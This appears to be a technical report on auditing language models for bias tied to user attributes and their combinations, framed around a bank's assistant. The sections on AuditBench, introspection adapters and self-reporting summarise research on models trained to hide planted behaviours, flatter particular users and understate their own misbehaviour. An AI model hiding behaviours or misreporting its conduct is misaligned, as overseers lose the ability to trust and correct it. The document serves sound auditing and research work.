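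The models in this experiment were imitating users, not answering them, so the bank's assistant may behave differently. Still, a bank that wants to separate the effects of age and inferred income should probably state the same income in both versions rather than just say that income is irrelevant. It should also run the test without stating an income, because adding a fact can change the effect being measured. In some of the models, stating a preference for muted colours weakened the effect of the user's attitude to risk on decisions about risk.

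### What "worse than either attribute alone" detects

Many audits report intersectional bias, meaning bias tied to a combination of attributes, when users with the combination fare worse than users with any one of the attributes alone. In the bank's example, this rule compares older rural users with older city users (55%) and younger rural users (50%). It flags bias when the rate for older rural users is 85%, but also when it is 65%, where the two effects only add up. It misses the masking case, where the rate for older rural users is 50%, because that is lower than the 55% for older city users.

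The rule correctly identifies older rural users as worse off, since at 65% they still get the worst service of the four groups. But it wrongly treats this as evidence of an effect specific to the combination of age and location. If the effects of age and location simply add up, removing each one solves the problem. If there is a 20-point interaction, the bank also has to find out why the assistant treats older rural users differently from everyone else.

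Whether two effects add up depends on the scale. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), which presents an audit method for simulated consumer choices, uses log-odds because the contributions of different parts of a prompt add up on that scale, whereas probabilities are compressed near 0% and 100%. The choice makes little difference for the bank's original figures, where adding the effects in log-odds predicts 64.7% instead of 65%. It matters much more for rare outcomes. With rates of 2%, 6% and 5% for the first three groups, adding percentages predicts 9% for older rural users, and adding log-odds predicts 14%. If the actual rate were 14%, there would be a five-point interaction when measured in percentages but no interaction in log-odds.

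The bank should choose the scale before seeing the results. Percentages are better for counting needless appointments, while log-odds more closely match how a model combines evidence.

### How factorial designs cope with many combinations

Two attributes with two values each need only four versions of a question. Six attributes with five values each form 5⁶ = 15,625 full profiles, so asking each of the bank's 400 questions with every profile would take 6.25 million requests. The same six attributes form 15 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 375 pairs of values.

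Changing one attribute at a time needs far fewer requests but can't reveal interactions between attributes, as *BiAxisBias* (2026) points out about its main test of prompt features. A factorial design varies all the attributes together and uses every reply to estimate every effect. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta, 2025) explains the method with an experiment on people. Each of 96 Californian lawyers received an email from a supposed client accused of drunk driving. The emails signalled the client's race, gender and income, with two values for each, and 12 lawyers received each of the eight versions.

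All 96 lawyers contribute to each estimate. White clients got replies from 18 of 48 lawyers and Black clients from 9 of 48, a difference of about 19 percentage points with a standard error of about 9. The design also varies income separately from race, which helps with the earlier problem that a name can signal class as well as race.

Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. The racial gap was 25 points for low-income clients and 12.5 points for high-income ones, so the interaction between race and income was 12.5 points. Its standard error was about 18 points, which is too large to tell whether income changes the racial gap. Estimating an interaction requires comparing four groups of 24 lawyers instead of two groups of 48. This doubles the standard error, so the researchers would need about four times as many lawyers to measure the interaction as precisely as the main effect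 of race.

By the same arithmetic, if the bank asks 400 questions in all four versions and the replies vary independently, the smallest interaction it can reliably detect is about 13 points. It would probably find an interaction of 20 points but miss one of 5.

When there are too many profiles to test them all, an auditor can draw profiles at random. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) randomises each attribute of the hotels in its prompts independently, over thousands of trials, to estimate the average effect of each. With six attributes of five values, 10,000 random profiles would include each value about 2,000 times and each pair of values about 400 times, but each full profile less than once on average. A sample like this is large enough to estimate separate effects well and to detect large interactions between pairs, but not to show how the assistant treats one particular profile.

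The auditor also needs a variety of questions. In *Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective*, Yanaka, He and colleagues (2025) found that the same combination of attributes led to different biased answers in different contexts.

### The Additive Intersectional Screen

In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) developed the Additive Intersectional Screen to search many pairs of attributes for interactions. They tested it on 10,000 fictional Indians described in prompts, not on users. Each fictional person had six attributes: gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion and caste. Models read a short scene about each person and rated statements such as "This person is the life of the party". The 82 ratings combine into nine scores, including anxiety and depression.

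With nine scores, the rule about faring worse than either attribute alone becomes a comparison of distances. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety than a reference group, and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add up, a Muslim woman is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference, farther than either attribute alone would put her, so the rule flags her. In general, if two attributes shift the scores by *u* and *v*, and *u* is at least as long as *v*, then

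‖*u* + *v*‖² − ‖*u*‖² = ‖*v*‖² + 2*u*·*v*.

The rule flags the combination whenever this quantity is positive, which is always the case unless the two shifts point in strongly opposite directions. If the shifts are equal in length, the rule flags every pair less than 120° apart, even when the attributes don't interact.

The screen starts instead from a regression that predicts each person's scores by adding up separate effects:

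*ŷ* = *c* + *β*(gender) + *β*(age) + *β*(orientation) + *β*(status) + *β*(religion) + *β*(caste).

The residual is the difference between the actual scores and this prediction. For each subgroup, such as queer transgender people, the screen averages the residuals and measures the length of the average. This length, the additive residual distance, is close to zero if the attributes' effects are additive, and it grows with an interaction in any direction.

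Checking whether a distance is larger than chance would produce requires comparison data without interactions. To create these data, the screen keeps each person's predicted scores, randomly flips the sign of each person's residual, and adds the two together. An interaction pushes a whole subgroup's residuals in one direction, so the random flips cancel it, while the separate effects remain in the predicted scores. The screen repeats this 2,000 times and sets a threshold designed to limit the chance of even one false flag, across all subgroups, to 5%. A common alternative shuffles the identities among the people, but this also removes the separate effects. It therefore tests whether identity matters at all, and separate effects alone are enough to produce a positive result.

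| | Additive Intersectional Screen | Worse than either attribute alone |
|---|---|---|
| False flags per synthetic dataset with no interactions | 0.09 | 66.1 |
| Share of planted interactions recovered | 84% | 32% |
| Share of 738 real subgroups flagged, average of 13 open models | 3.0% | 7.1% |

The 66.1 false flags come from running the rule with shuffled identities. The 32% comes from a repaired version that uses the screen's own comparison data. This version fixes the false flags but still misses interactions that hardly change a subgroup's distance from the average. The unrepaired rule recovered 48% of the planted interactions, but only 6% of its flags were correct.

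The comparison favours the screen somewhat, because the researchers planted interactions like those the screen had found in real answers. When they put the whole interaction into a single rating, the screen recovered 53%, while a separate regression for each rating recovered 97%. However, only about half of the regressions' flags were correct. An auditor who expects a narrow effect, such as a change in one recommendation, should test that outcome directly.

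In the 13 open models, the screen flagged an average of 22 subgroups and the older rule flagged 52, with only about nine in common. The strongest interactions in every model were between gender identity and sexual orientation. They were small in practical terms, and a typical model rated queer transgender people 0.28 points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale than the separate effects of the two labels would predict. The effect weakened or disappeared in most models when the researchers reworded the prompts. About half of all flagged subgroups were significant again in a fresh sample.

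The screen also missed an interaction between caste and class because too few people had each combination. To find it, the researchers used quartets, which are four copies of the same description that differ only in two labels. Changing "Brahmin" to "Dalit" and "rich" to "poor working class" showed a clear interaction in 12 of the 13 models. The bank could likewise screen random profiles for promising pairs of attributes, then test those pairs with four versions of each question.

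### Interactions that come from rounding

The screen's error control is weaker when answers are whole numbers, as questionnaire ratings usually are. Suppose a model's underlying score for a statement is 2.2, and two attributes each add 0.2. With either attribute alone, the score is 2.4, which rounds to 2, but with both it is 2.6, which rounds to 3. The reported ratings then show an interaction that the underlying scores don't have.

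The screen raised at least one false flag in 20% of synthetic datasets with rounded answers. That figure excludes subgroups where rounding alone had created a detectable interaction; including them raises it to 40%. The other published methods raised false flags in 73% to 100% of datasets. Rahul and colleagues therefore advise confirming single flags on such data with a model designed for ordered categories.

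Reducing the bank assistant's answers to two endings is an extreme form of rounding. Suppose the probability of "see an adviser" is 44% for a younger city user, and being older or living in the countryside each adds 4 points. At temperature 0, the assistant recommends the website to everyone except older rural users, whose probability is 52%. An auditor who saw only the endings would find that neither attribute changes the answer by itself, but both together do. Reading the probabilities, or asking each question several times at a normal temperature, would show that the effects add up.

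### HInter and hidden bias

*HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches for hidden intersectional bias, in which changing either of two attributes alone leaves a model's output the same but changing both alters it. The tool replaces words that refer to race, gender or body in an existing text and checks whether the output changes. GPT-3.5 classified one film review as negative, and still did so after the tool changed either "British" to "Pakistani" or "people" to "trans women". When the tool made both changes, GPT-3.5 classified the review as positive.

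To keep the texts comparable, HInter discards any altered text whose grammatical structure differs from the original's, which removed almost 98% of the altered texts. Across 18 models and five datasets, mostly of legal documents, 14.61% of the texts with two attributes changed produced a different output. Of these cases, 16.62% were hidden, meaning that an auditor who tested only one attribute at a time would have missed them.

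But a hidden failure can occur without an interaction, because two small additive effects can cross a threshold together, as in the bank's example at temperature 0. When Rahul and colleagues applied HInter's rule to their quartets, it reported hidden failures for every pair of attributes in every model, including a pair they had chosen because they expected little interaction. The rule also flagged nearly every rating in simulated data with only additive effects. Its results agreed with a direct measure of the interaction only slightly more often than chance (Cohen's *κ* = 0.059, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

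HInter's rule also lacks a paraphrase baseline, so some of the output changes may reflect a general sensitivity to wording. GPT-3.5's output changed for 91% of the altered texts about European Union law, where each document can have several of 100 labels and any change to the set counts. For film reviews, which have only two labels, the figure was 7%. Some edits also change more than someone's identity. One reported edit replaces "cute" with "manly" in praise of a cartoon, which changes what the review says about the cartoon.

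Souani and colleagues tested 18 models, 16 of which were classifiers fine-tuned on legal data. They didn't compare these classifiers with their base models, so it is unclear from their results whether fine-tuning caused the failures. All the attributes belonged to people mentioned in the texts, not to users.

### ComFair and the missing comparisons

*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* tests ten models on ComFair, a benchmark that adds further attributes to existing fairness questions about one attribute. For example, a question about a man and a woman choosing their degree subjects becomes one about an Asian man and an Asian woman, with the same right answer. ComFair contains 479,066 of these expanded questions, each paired with its original.

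For questions with a right answer, ComFair reports how often adding an attribute to the prompt changes whether the model's answer is correct. Aggravation is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong, and masking is the share of originally wrong answers that become correct. This use of "masking" is different from one attribute hiding another's effect. In a task where the model judges whether a text is biased, adding "White" to texts about gender made 44% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correct answers wrong and 15% of its wrong answers correct. Adding "Black" gave an aggravation rate of 34% and a masking rate of 44%. The changes often cancelled out in average scores. Some models' rankings also changed, so a ranking based on one attribute may not hold when prompts mention several.

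These results show that models are sensitive to added attributes, but not that the attributes interact. To measure an interaction between gender and race, an auditor needs four versions of a text: one with neither attribute, one with each alone and one with both. Each ComFair pair supplies only two, such as gender alone and gender with race. If the word "Black" shifted a model's judgement by the same amount in every text, regardless of gender, ComFair would still report aggravation and masking. Rahul and colleagues make the same objection, that the method has no additive baseline. The ComFair paper rightly calls the benchmark a sensitivity audit, but its suggestion that fairness is "not simply compositional across attributes" goes further than these pairs can support.

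### When models follow only one attribute

Models can also go wrong by ignoring one of two attributes. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) had eight models answer survey questions as members of groups such as Black Republicans, then compared the answers with those of real people in 15 American surveys. A model makes one characteristic set of errors when it imitates Black respondents and another when it imitates Republicans. If it used both attributes when imitating Black Republicans, its errors should resemble the sum of the two sets. Instead, in 75% to 81% of cases, its errors more closely resembled those for one attribute alone.

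These percentages are hard to interpret alone because the better of two single attributes has two chances to win. The researchers therefore built artificial cases where they knew whether the effects added up. For GPT-4o mini, one attribute won 40% of the time when they did and 84% when only one attribute mattered. The model's actual figure, 78%, is much closer to the second. Asking the models to reason step by step or to combine both identities did not help. Real people's answers were close to additive, so the models were failing to reproduce a simple pattern.

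When a model followed one attribute and dropped another, the one it followed had more influence on real people's answers in only 53% to 58% of cases, barely above chance.

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) gives related evidence that adding attributes can dilute their influence. The researchers asked five models how a person with certain attributes would rate a text, trying every combination of up to nine attributes, and compared the answers with real people's ratings. Where attributes helped at all, agreement usually peaked with one to three and fell when the prompt contained the full set. Part of this could come from the method, since the researchers reported the best combination of each size, and eight attributes, for example, give 28 pairs to choose from but only one full set. This can't be the whole explanation, because eight attributes give even more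 combinations of four (70), yet the peaks usually came earlier.

Both experiments test how well models imitate people, not how models treat users. They still give the bank a reason to test age in prompts that contain as many other facts as its software normally supplies. An effect that is clear when age is the only fact could disappear when the prompt also includes income, location and occupation, or a different attribute could have a larger effect.

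### Patient gender and substance use in clinical notes

Evidence about combined attributes in fine-tuned language models is scarce. In the closest example, *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked models to read the social history section of hospital notes and decide whether a patient used drugs. They measured the false positive rate, the share of patients without recorded drug use whom the model labelled as current or past users. Gender here is an attribute of the patient, not the user, and drinking or smoking is part of the note's content.

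For substance use, the researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after fine-tuning. The base model wrongly reported drug use for 73% of patients who drank and 37% of those who did not. Fine-tuning on similar notes lowered these rates to 32% and 12%, narrowing the gap from 36 points to 20. Deleting the mentions of alcohol lowered the fine-tuned model's rate for drinkers from 32% to 27%. These mentions therefore explain some of the gap, but drinkers' notes probably differ in other ways too.

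Sakib and colleagues also conclude that gender and substance use compound each other. We can calculate this interaction from the rates they report. It is the amount by which the rate for men who drink or smoke exceeds the rate predicted by adding the separate effects of gender and substance use.

| Model and substance | Women without / with the substance | Men without / with the substance | Interaction |
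|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, not fine-tuned: alcohol | 29.1% / 53.7% | 28.4% / 71.2% | 18.2 points |
| Llama 70B, not fine-tuned: smoking | 27.0% / 50.9% | 33.0% / 66.7% | 9.8 points |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned: alcohol | 9.4% / 22.0% | 15.8% / 36.5% | 8.2 points |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned: smoking | 6.3% / 24.6% | 8.5% / 42.9% | 16.1 points |

All four interactions are positive, which fits the claim that the two compound. But the evidence is weak, because the rates imply that only 41 women and 104 men had notes that recorded drinking. The 95% margins of error on the four interactions are about 16 to 21 points, and each interval includes zero. The size of the interactions also depends on the scale. Adding log-odds instead of percentages gives a predicted fine-tuned model rate of 34% for men who drink, less than 3 points below the actual 36.5%. For men who smoke, the prediction is 31%, which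 leaves a gap of 12 points.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model has 8 billion parameters and the other has 70 billion. The difference between the models is also inconsistent, since the fine-tuned model has the smaller interaction for alcohol but the larger one for smoking. Isolating the effect would require the gender figures for the 8-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning.

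### Planted correlations with several attributes

The audits by Rahul and colleagues and by Rennard and Xypolopoulos suggest that a base model may start fine-tuning with a few small interactions between attributes and a tendency to follow one attribute at a time. But they don't show what a model will learn from data in which several attributes correlate with the answer. If the bank's staff had sent only older rural customers to an adviser for simple questions, the training data would contain an interaction, and a model could learn it even if interactions are rare in ordinary models.

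The toy model from earlier, whose age weight settled at 1.1, shows how correlated attributes could mislead the bank. Suppose all the older customers in the training data live in the countryside and all the younger ones in the city. If both cues are equally clear and both weights start at zero, training splits the 1.1 into two weights of 0.55. On a borderline question, the model still sends older rural customers to an adviser 75% of the time and younger city customers 25% of the time, but it sends the two mixed groups 50% of the time. A swap test that changes only age or only location would show an effect of 25 points, while one that changes both would show the full 50 points.

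Real cues are seldom equally clear. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) shows, mainly for image models, that a network can favour an easier cue over a more predictive one. If location appears in every system prompt and age only in occasional remarks, the assistant might rely almost entirely on location. A test of age alone would then find little, even if the age correlation in the data was just as strong.

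The nearest direct experiment also comes from images. *MiMu* (2025) trained classifiers on pictures in which the background, a watermark or both correlated with the correct label, then tested them on pictures where the background no longer helped. Models trained with only the background shortcut did worst, those trained with only the watermark did best, and those trained with both fell in between. Adding the watermark, the weaker shortcut, therefore seems to have reduced reliance on the background. If user attributes behaved the same way, adding up the effects of two correlations planted separately would overestimate their effect when planted together. But the experiment measured accuracy, not how much the output changed when each shortcut changed.

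No published experiment seems to have planted correlations with two user attributes in a language model's fine-tuning data and then tested all four combinations. The bank could do this by adding a second attribute, such as liking the colour blue, to its planned experiment with dog owners. It would use four training sets besides the control. The first would link "see an adviser" only to owning a dog, the second only to liking blue, the third to each attribute separately, and the fourth only to the combination of the two. The bank would then ask every test question in four versions, in which the user has neither attribute, only the dog, only the liking for blue, or both. The third set would show whether the two correlations add up or one masks the other, and the fourth would show how readily a model learns a rule about a combination.

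The bank should count the conflict cases in its records for each combination of attributes. Its 500 simple questions from older customers might include only 20 from older city customers, too few to teach the model much about that group. The bank should also keep all four versions of its test questions to rerun after any repair, because training a model to ignore one attribute can make it treat people differently based on another.

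## Searching for attributes nobody thought to test

A swap test can detect reliance only on the attributes the auditor chose to swap. The bank has tested age and location, but its records could also link "see an adviser" to customers who write formally, make spelling mistakes or mention a branch by name. The main obstacle is thinking of the attribute, since testing one more on 400 questions takes only 800 requests. The bank also can't rely on low confidence to find the affected replies, because confidence measures and probes both failed in the experiments with planted surnames.

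Several methods search for candidate attributes automatically. Some need only query access to the model, while others need its training data or weights.

### Searching with queries alone

An auditor who can only query a model can have another language model propose attributes to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated this for decisions with two possible answers in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). They tested seven models on whether to interview a job applicant (1,336 CVs), approve a loan (2,500 applications) or admit a student (1,500 applications). The attributes belonged to the applicants described in the prompt, not to the user.

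The program sorts the inputs for a task into ten groups of similar texts and shows a language model three texts from each, without any decisions. The model proposes features that could plausibly affect a decision, with instructions for adding and removing each one. For the bank, it might propose "mentions a branch by name", and the program would then write each customer's question once with a branch name and once without. A judge model discards features whose edits also change something else. This removed 42% of the candidates.

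The tested model then decides on both versions of each text, and McNemar's test checks whether the flips go mostly in one direction. The program starts with about 200 texts and doubles the sample at each stage, so it can stop early when the evidence is strong. Checking the results repeatedly would normally produce more false alarms. To prevent this, the program sets a stricter threshold at the early stages. If McNemar's statistic has to exceed *c* on the full set of texts, then after a share *t* of them it has to exceed

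*c*/*t*.

For a single feature, *c* is the usual 3.84, so the statistic would have to exceed 15.4 after a quarter of the texts and 7.7 after half. With 100 features, the Bonferroni correction raises *c* to about 12.1. The program also drops a feature when its simulated chance of becoming significant is below 1%. These two rules cut the cost by about a third.

Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for influences that a model doesn't disclose, so the program also checks the reasoning the model writes before each decision. It drops a feature if the reasoning mentions it in more than 30% of either the ordinary responses or the pairs where the decision flipped. A remark that the feature is irrelevant counts as a mention. The bank should leave this filter out, because a customer who gets the wrong ending is no better off if the assistant mentions her age.

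The search found 52 significant influences that the models rarely cited. Most were shifts of 2 to 6 percentage points. In six of the models, every gender effect favoured women and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. Earlier researchers working by hand had found the gender and race effects in hiring, but some of the other findings were new. QwQ-32B's interview rate was 4 points higher when applicants' CVs showed better Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. Two Gemma models had loan approval rates 3 to 5 points higher when the application suggested good English or had a formal tone. These two features could also affect a chatbot's answers to users, since every message has a tone and a level of English.

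In five repeats of the loan search on one model, the program found a gender effect every time and an effect of English proficiency four times. Arcuschin and colleagues also planted biases through the system prompt, telling the model either to hide the bias or to state it. The program detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly filtered out all 40 stated ones. Since all 80 cases contained a planted bias, this test does not measure how often the program reports an influence that isn't there. About a third of the influences it reported in the main experiment have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which is a good reason to test them again.

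The program relies on McNemar's test, so it would miss a case like assistant C, whose flips cancel out. It can also miss rare attributes, because it bases its proposals on only 30 texts. If 2% of the bank's customers mention a passbook, there is a 55% chance that none of 30 randomly chosen messages mentions one, and the language model would then have to propose the attribute without seeing an example.

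### Tracing a fault to the training data

Developers usually assemble fine-tuning data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn to associate incidental features of a collection with the behaviour it teaches. It introduces SURF, which searches for these faults using only queries to the model, and TURF, which traces a fault to the training data and so needs access to that data.

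SURF starts with a description of a fault, such as contradicting the user for no good reason, and a long list of features a prompt could have, such as being in Russian. In each round, a language model writes roughly 360 prompts, each combining up to five features. A judge model scores each response from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the fault. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and weights each feature by the total score of the kept prompts that contain it.

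Suppose the bank searches for needless referrals to an adviser and SURF keeps three prompts, with scores of 90, 80 and 40. The first two mention a pension and the third mentions a loan, so pensions get a weight of 170 and loans get 40. SURF will use pensions about four times as often as loans in the next round.

Murray and colleagues used this search to find faults in all seven models they tested. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." When they reworded the prompts and drew 100 responses to each version, the faults typically recurred in tens of percent of the responses. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made the faults much rarer in Claude models, so the bank should run such a search with its own system prompt.

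TURF works backwards from a faulty response. Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3, an open model whose developers have released its roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples. SURF had found that Tülu 3 sometimes wrote computer code that nobody had asked for when the prompt used formal vocabulary. TURF traced the fault in four steps:

1. A language model described every training prompt and every training response with ten short phrases each. TURF sorted the phrases about prompts into 25,000 groups of similar meaning.
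2. One judge model described the faulty response without knowing what was wrong with it, and another picked out the phrases that described the fault. One of these was that the response "provides extensive code examples".
3. TURF found the 1,000 phrases about training responses that were closest in meaning to this one.
4. It looked up the prompts that went with those responses and counted how often they shared each feature of the faulty prompt. Highly formal and elaborate vocabulary had the highest count, at 831.

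A simple word search supports the result. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single collection of coding exercises. On its own, the count of 831 out of 1,000 could mislead, because TURF doesn't compare it with how common the feature is overall. If four-fifths of all the training prompts used formal vocabulary, that count would mean very little.

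Murray and colleagues have stronger evidence for another fault, because they changed the data and retrained the model. About 250 training examples correct a false assumption, such as the one in "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" Tülu 3 learned to deny true claims with the same wording, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Models trained with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accept true claims, made this mistake less often. All the retrained models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

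None of these triggers is a demographic attribute, although formal vocabulary can be a cue to a user's education. Another fault depended on the user's language. When asked in English how many planets the solar system has, Tülu 3 named all eight, but when asked in Malay it gave only the number. All three sizes of the model, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, tended to give short answers in Malay and Indonesian.

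Unlike UNMASK, TURF needs a faulty reply to start from. The bank could give it a simple question from an older customer that the assistant wrongly sent to an adviser. TURF would gather training replies with the same ending and count the features of the messages that prompted them. It considers only features that the customer's question also has, so it could identify a word like "passbook" as the trigger, but not the complexity of the other questions.

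### Comparing the model with its base model

An auditor with access to both the base model and the fine-tuned model can look directly for what changed, which researchers call model diffing. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this with logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. For a token *v* after a text *x*, they compute

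Δ(*v*, *x*) = *ℓ*₁(*v*, *x*) − *ℓ*₀(*v*, *x*),

where *ℓ*₁ is the fine-tuned model's logit and *ℓ*₀ the base model's. The texts are ordinary web pages that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. With the recommended settings, the method reads the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then ranks all tokens by how many lists they appear on. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes may give "cake" a higher score even in a text about football. The rise may be too small for the model ever to write the word there, but it still shows up in the ranking.

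Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to have 52 odd habits and to hide them. The top tokens included words related to at least a third of the habits. For example, "chocolate" ranked eighth, and one of the habits was adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. This result probably overstates what an auditor would learn, because Kocher and colleagues already knew the habits when they looked for matching words. Some tokens also reveal only a topic. "JavaScript" was on the list because of a habit involving semicolons, which nobody could have guessed from the word alone.

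The choice of texts matters for finding correlations with user attributes. The researchers detected one habit, mentioning colours in Spanish answers, only when they used Spanish or multilingual texts. Similarly, if the bank used web pages, it might find that fine-tuning had made "adviser" more likely in general, but not that the size of the change depended on the customer.

The bank could instead rank its customers' simple questions by how much fine-tuning raised the logit of "adviser" at the point where the reply gives its recommendation. If the top-ranked questions mostly mentioned branches or pensions, those words would be candidates for a swap test. Kocher and colleagues did not test this use of their method, so the bank should first try it on the model with the planted dog-ownership correlation.

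*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' internal activity instead of their outputs. The researchers train a separate network to describe the activity of both models with a shared dictionary of up to about 20,000 features, most of them reserved for differences between the models. In ten test models, the researchers found features they could strengthen or weaken to change the planted behaviour, but none of these behaviours depended on a user attribute. The method also needs about 200 million tokens of training text, so it makes sense to try Diff Mining first.

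### Which tools help an auditor

Finding evidence of a behaviour is only useful if the auditor can work out what the evidence means. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each version to have one of 14 behaviours and not to reveal it when asked. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. It made ten guesses about the behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

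| Additional tool | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply for it | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful conditions, a separate language model generated many varied prompts for the tool. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, the same tools did no better than chat alone. Other tools sometimes misled the agent. For instance, models steered towards honesty often described faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. The hardest quarter of the models had learned their behaviours from example conversations and had received the stronger of two kinds of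 training against disclosure. On these models, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Only one of the 14 behaviours clearly depends on who the user is. Models with this behaviour, called Contextual Optimism, give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely found it through chat alone, and none of the tools that use the model's internal activity helped. But the agent found it in 29 of 32 audits of two versions when it had the model write the user's messages. The model wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up by comparing how the model treated people from different AI companies, which is a kind of swap test.

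This result is encouraging for the bank, which could have its assistant write customers' messages and see which kinds of customer come up. The messages would only suggest attributes to test, because an assistant might write about pensioners just because many of the customers in its training data were pensioners. Contextual Optimism is also easier to find than the bank's correlation, because the researchers planted it.

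A model can also learn to describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used about 600 models with known planted behaviours to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model report what it has learned. An agent with this tool succeeded in 59% of AuditBench audits, about the same as the 58.0% for continuing raw text. In tests of Contextual Optimism and one other behaviour, the models never disclosed either without an adapter, but described them in 22% and 26% of responses with one.

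The adapter also produces false reports. In 15.8% of responses, it made models say that they deliberately underperformed, although their planted behaviours were different. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) has since raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 points by adding blends of the training models.

Sometimes an auditor suspects a behaviour but doesn't know which users trigger it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small fraction of a model's trainable weights on examples that openly show the suspected behaviour. Models that already had the behaviour in some hidden context learned to show it everywhere sooner than models that didn't. This difference in speed distinguished seven AuditBench models, including one with Contextual Optimism, from their shared base model.

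The bank could fine-tune both its assistant and the base model on examples of needless referrals. If the assistant learned to make them faster than the base model, that would suggest it already did so in some situations, but wouldn't show which customers received them. A general shift towards recommending an adviser might also make the assistant learn faster. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with other tools in a realistic audit.

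### Whether the model's reasoning reveals the influence

The easiest way to look for an unexpected attribute is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but this isn't reliable because the reasoning can leave out an attribute that affected the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more loan applications when a sentence said the applicant belonged to a minority religion instead of a majority one. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one version and as an acceptable risk in the other. Someone who read only one of the explanations would probably have found it reasonable.

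A model's mention of an attribute is also weak evidence that the attribute affected its decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Yet 17 of the 30 influences that the search found in the other models had no significant effect on Grok.

Instructions can stop a model from mentioning an attribute in its reasoning even though the attribute still influences its answers. Arcuschin and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to respond to political statements as a Republican, which raised its rate of agreement by 19 percentage points. Its reasoning mentioned this identity in 18% of the cases where the answer changed. When they also told the model to hide the identity, the mentions stopped, but the effect on its answers was 23 points.

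Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, studied attributes of the user, whereas the experiments above involved applicants and an assigned persona. They gave four models 50 requests for advice along with stored memories about the user, one of which contained a demographic attribute, such as "user is a 68-year-old". GPT-5 judged whether the advice was tailored to that attribute. The models could call a tool to report their own misbehaviour, and the researchers counted how often they did so when GPT-5 had found a problem.

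When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the problems on average. This figure covers tailored advice, following a misleading hint and exploiting a leaked answer. Their reports were often inaccurate. Across all the conditions, the judge rated 478 of the reported cases as medium or high in severity, but the models described 474 of them as low. The models were also less accurate at naming bias than either of the other two problems, and often described advice tailored to a demographic attribute as an attempt to please the user.

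This study measures whether the model calls a tool, so it doesn't show how often a model's reasoning mentions a user attribute that changed its answer. A model could discuss the user's age at length without calling the tool. The judge also saw only one version of each request and had instructions to assume an influence if the advice fitted the attribute suspiciously well. Some of the tailoring may have been appropriate.

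The bank can measure disclosure more directly if its assistant writes out its reasoning. Changing the customer's age changed the ending on 80 of 400 questions, so the bank could count how often the reasoning in those 80 pairs cites age. It should also count how often the reasoning cites the age stated in the prompt for the 56 questions whose answers changed after a harmless rewording. If the reasoning cites age equally often in both sets, the mentions help little in finding answers that depend on age.

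### Choosing a method and testing the candidates

The methods differ in what an auditor needs and in how much evidence supports using them for user attributes.

| Method | Access | Main cost | Evidence on false positives | Evidence on user attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing and swapping features (Arcuschin and colleagues) | Queries | About $240 per task and model | Corrects for multiple tests, but no test on unbiased models | Only attributes of applicants |
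| SURF | Queries | Up to 108,000 prompts per type of fault | Most faults recur after rewording | Found no demographic triggers |
| TURF | Training data | Describing every training example | No measured rate | Traced style and wording, not demographics |
| Diff Mining | Logits of both models | Reading 30,000 positions with each model | No measured rate | One habit specific to Spanish answers |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Weights of both models | About 200 million tokens of training | No measured rate | None |
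| Having the model write users' messages | Control over the chat format | Many generated prompts | Wrong guesses carry no penalty | Found Contextual Optimism in 29 of 32 audits |
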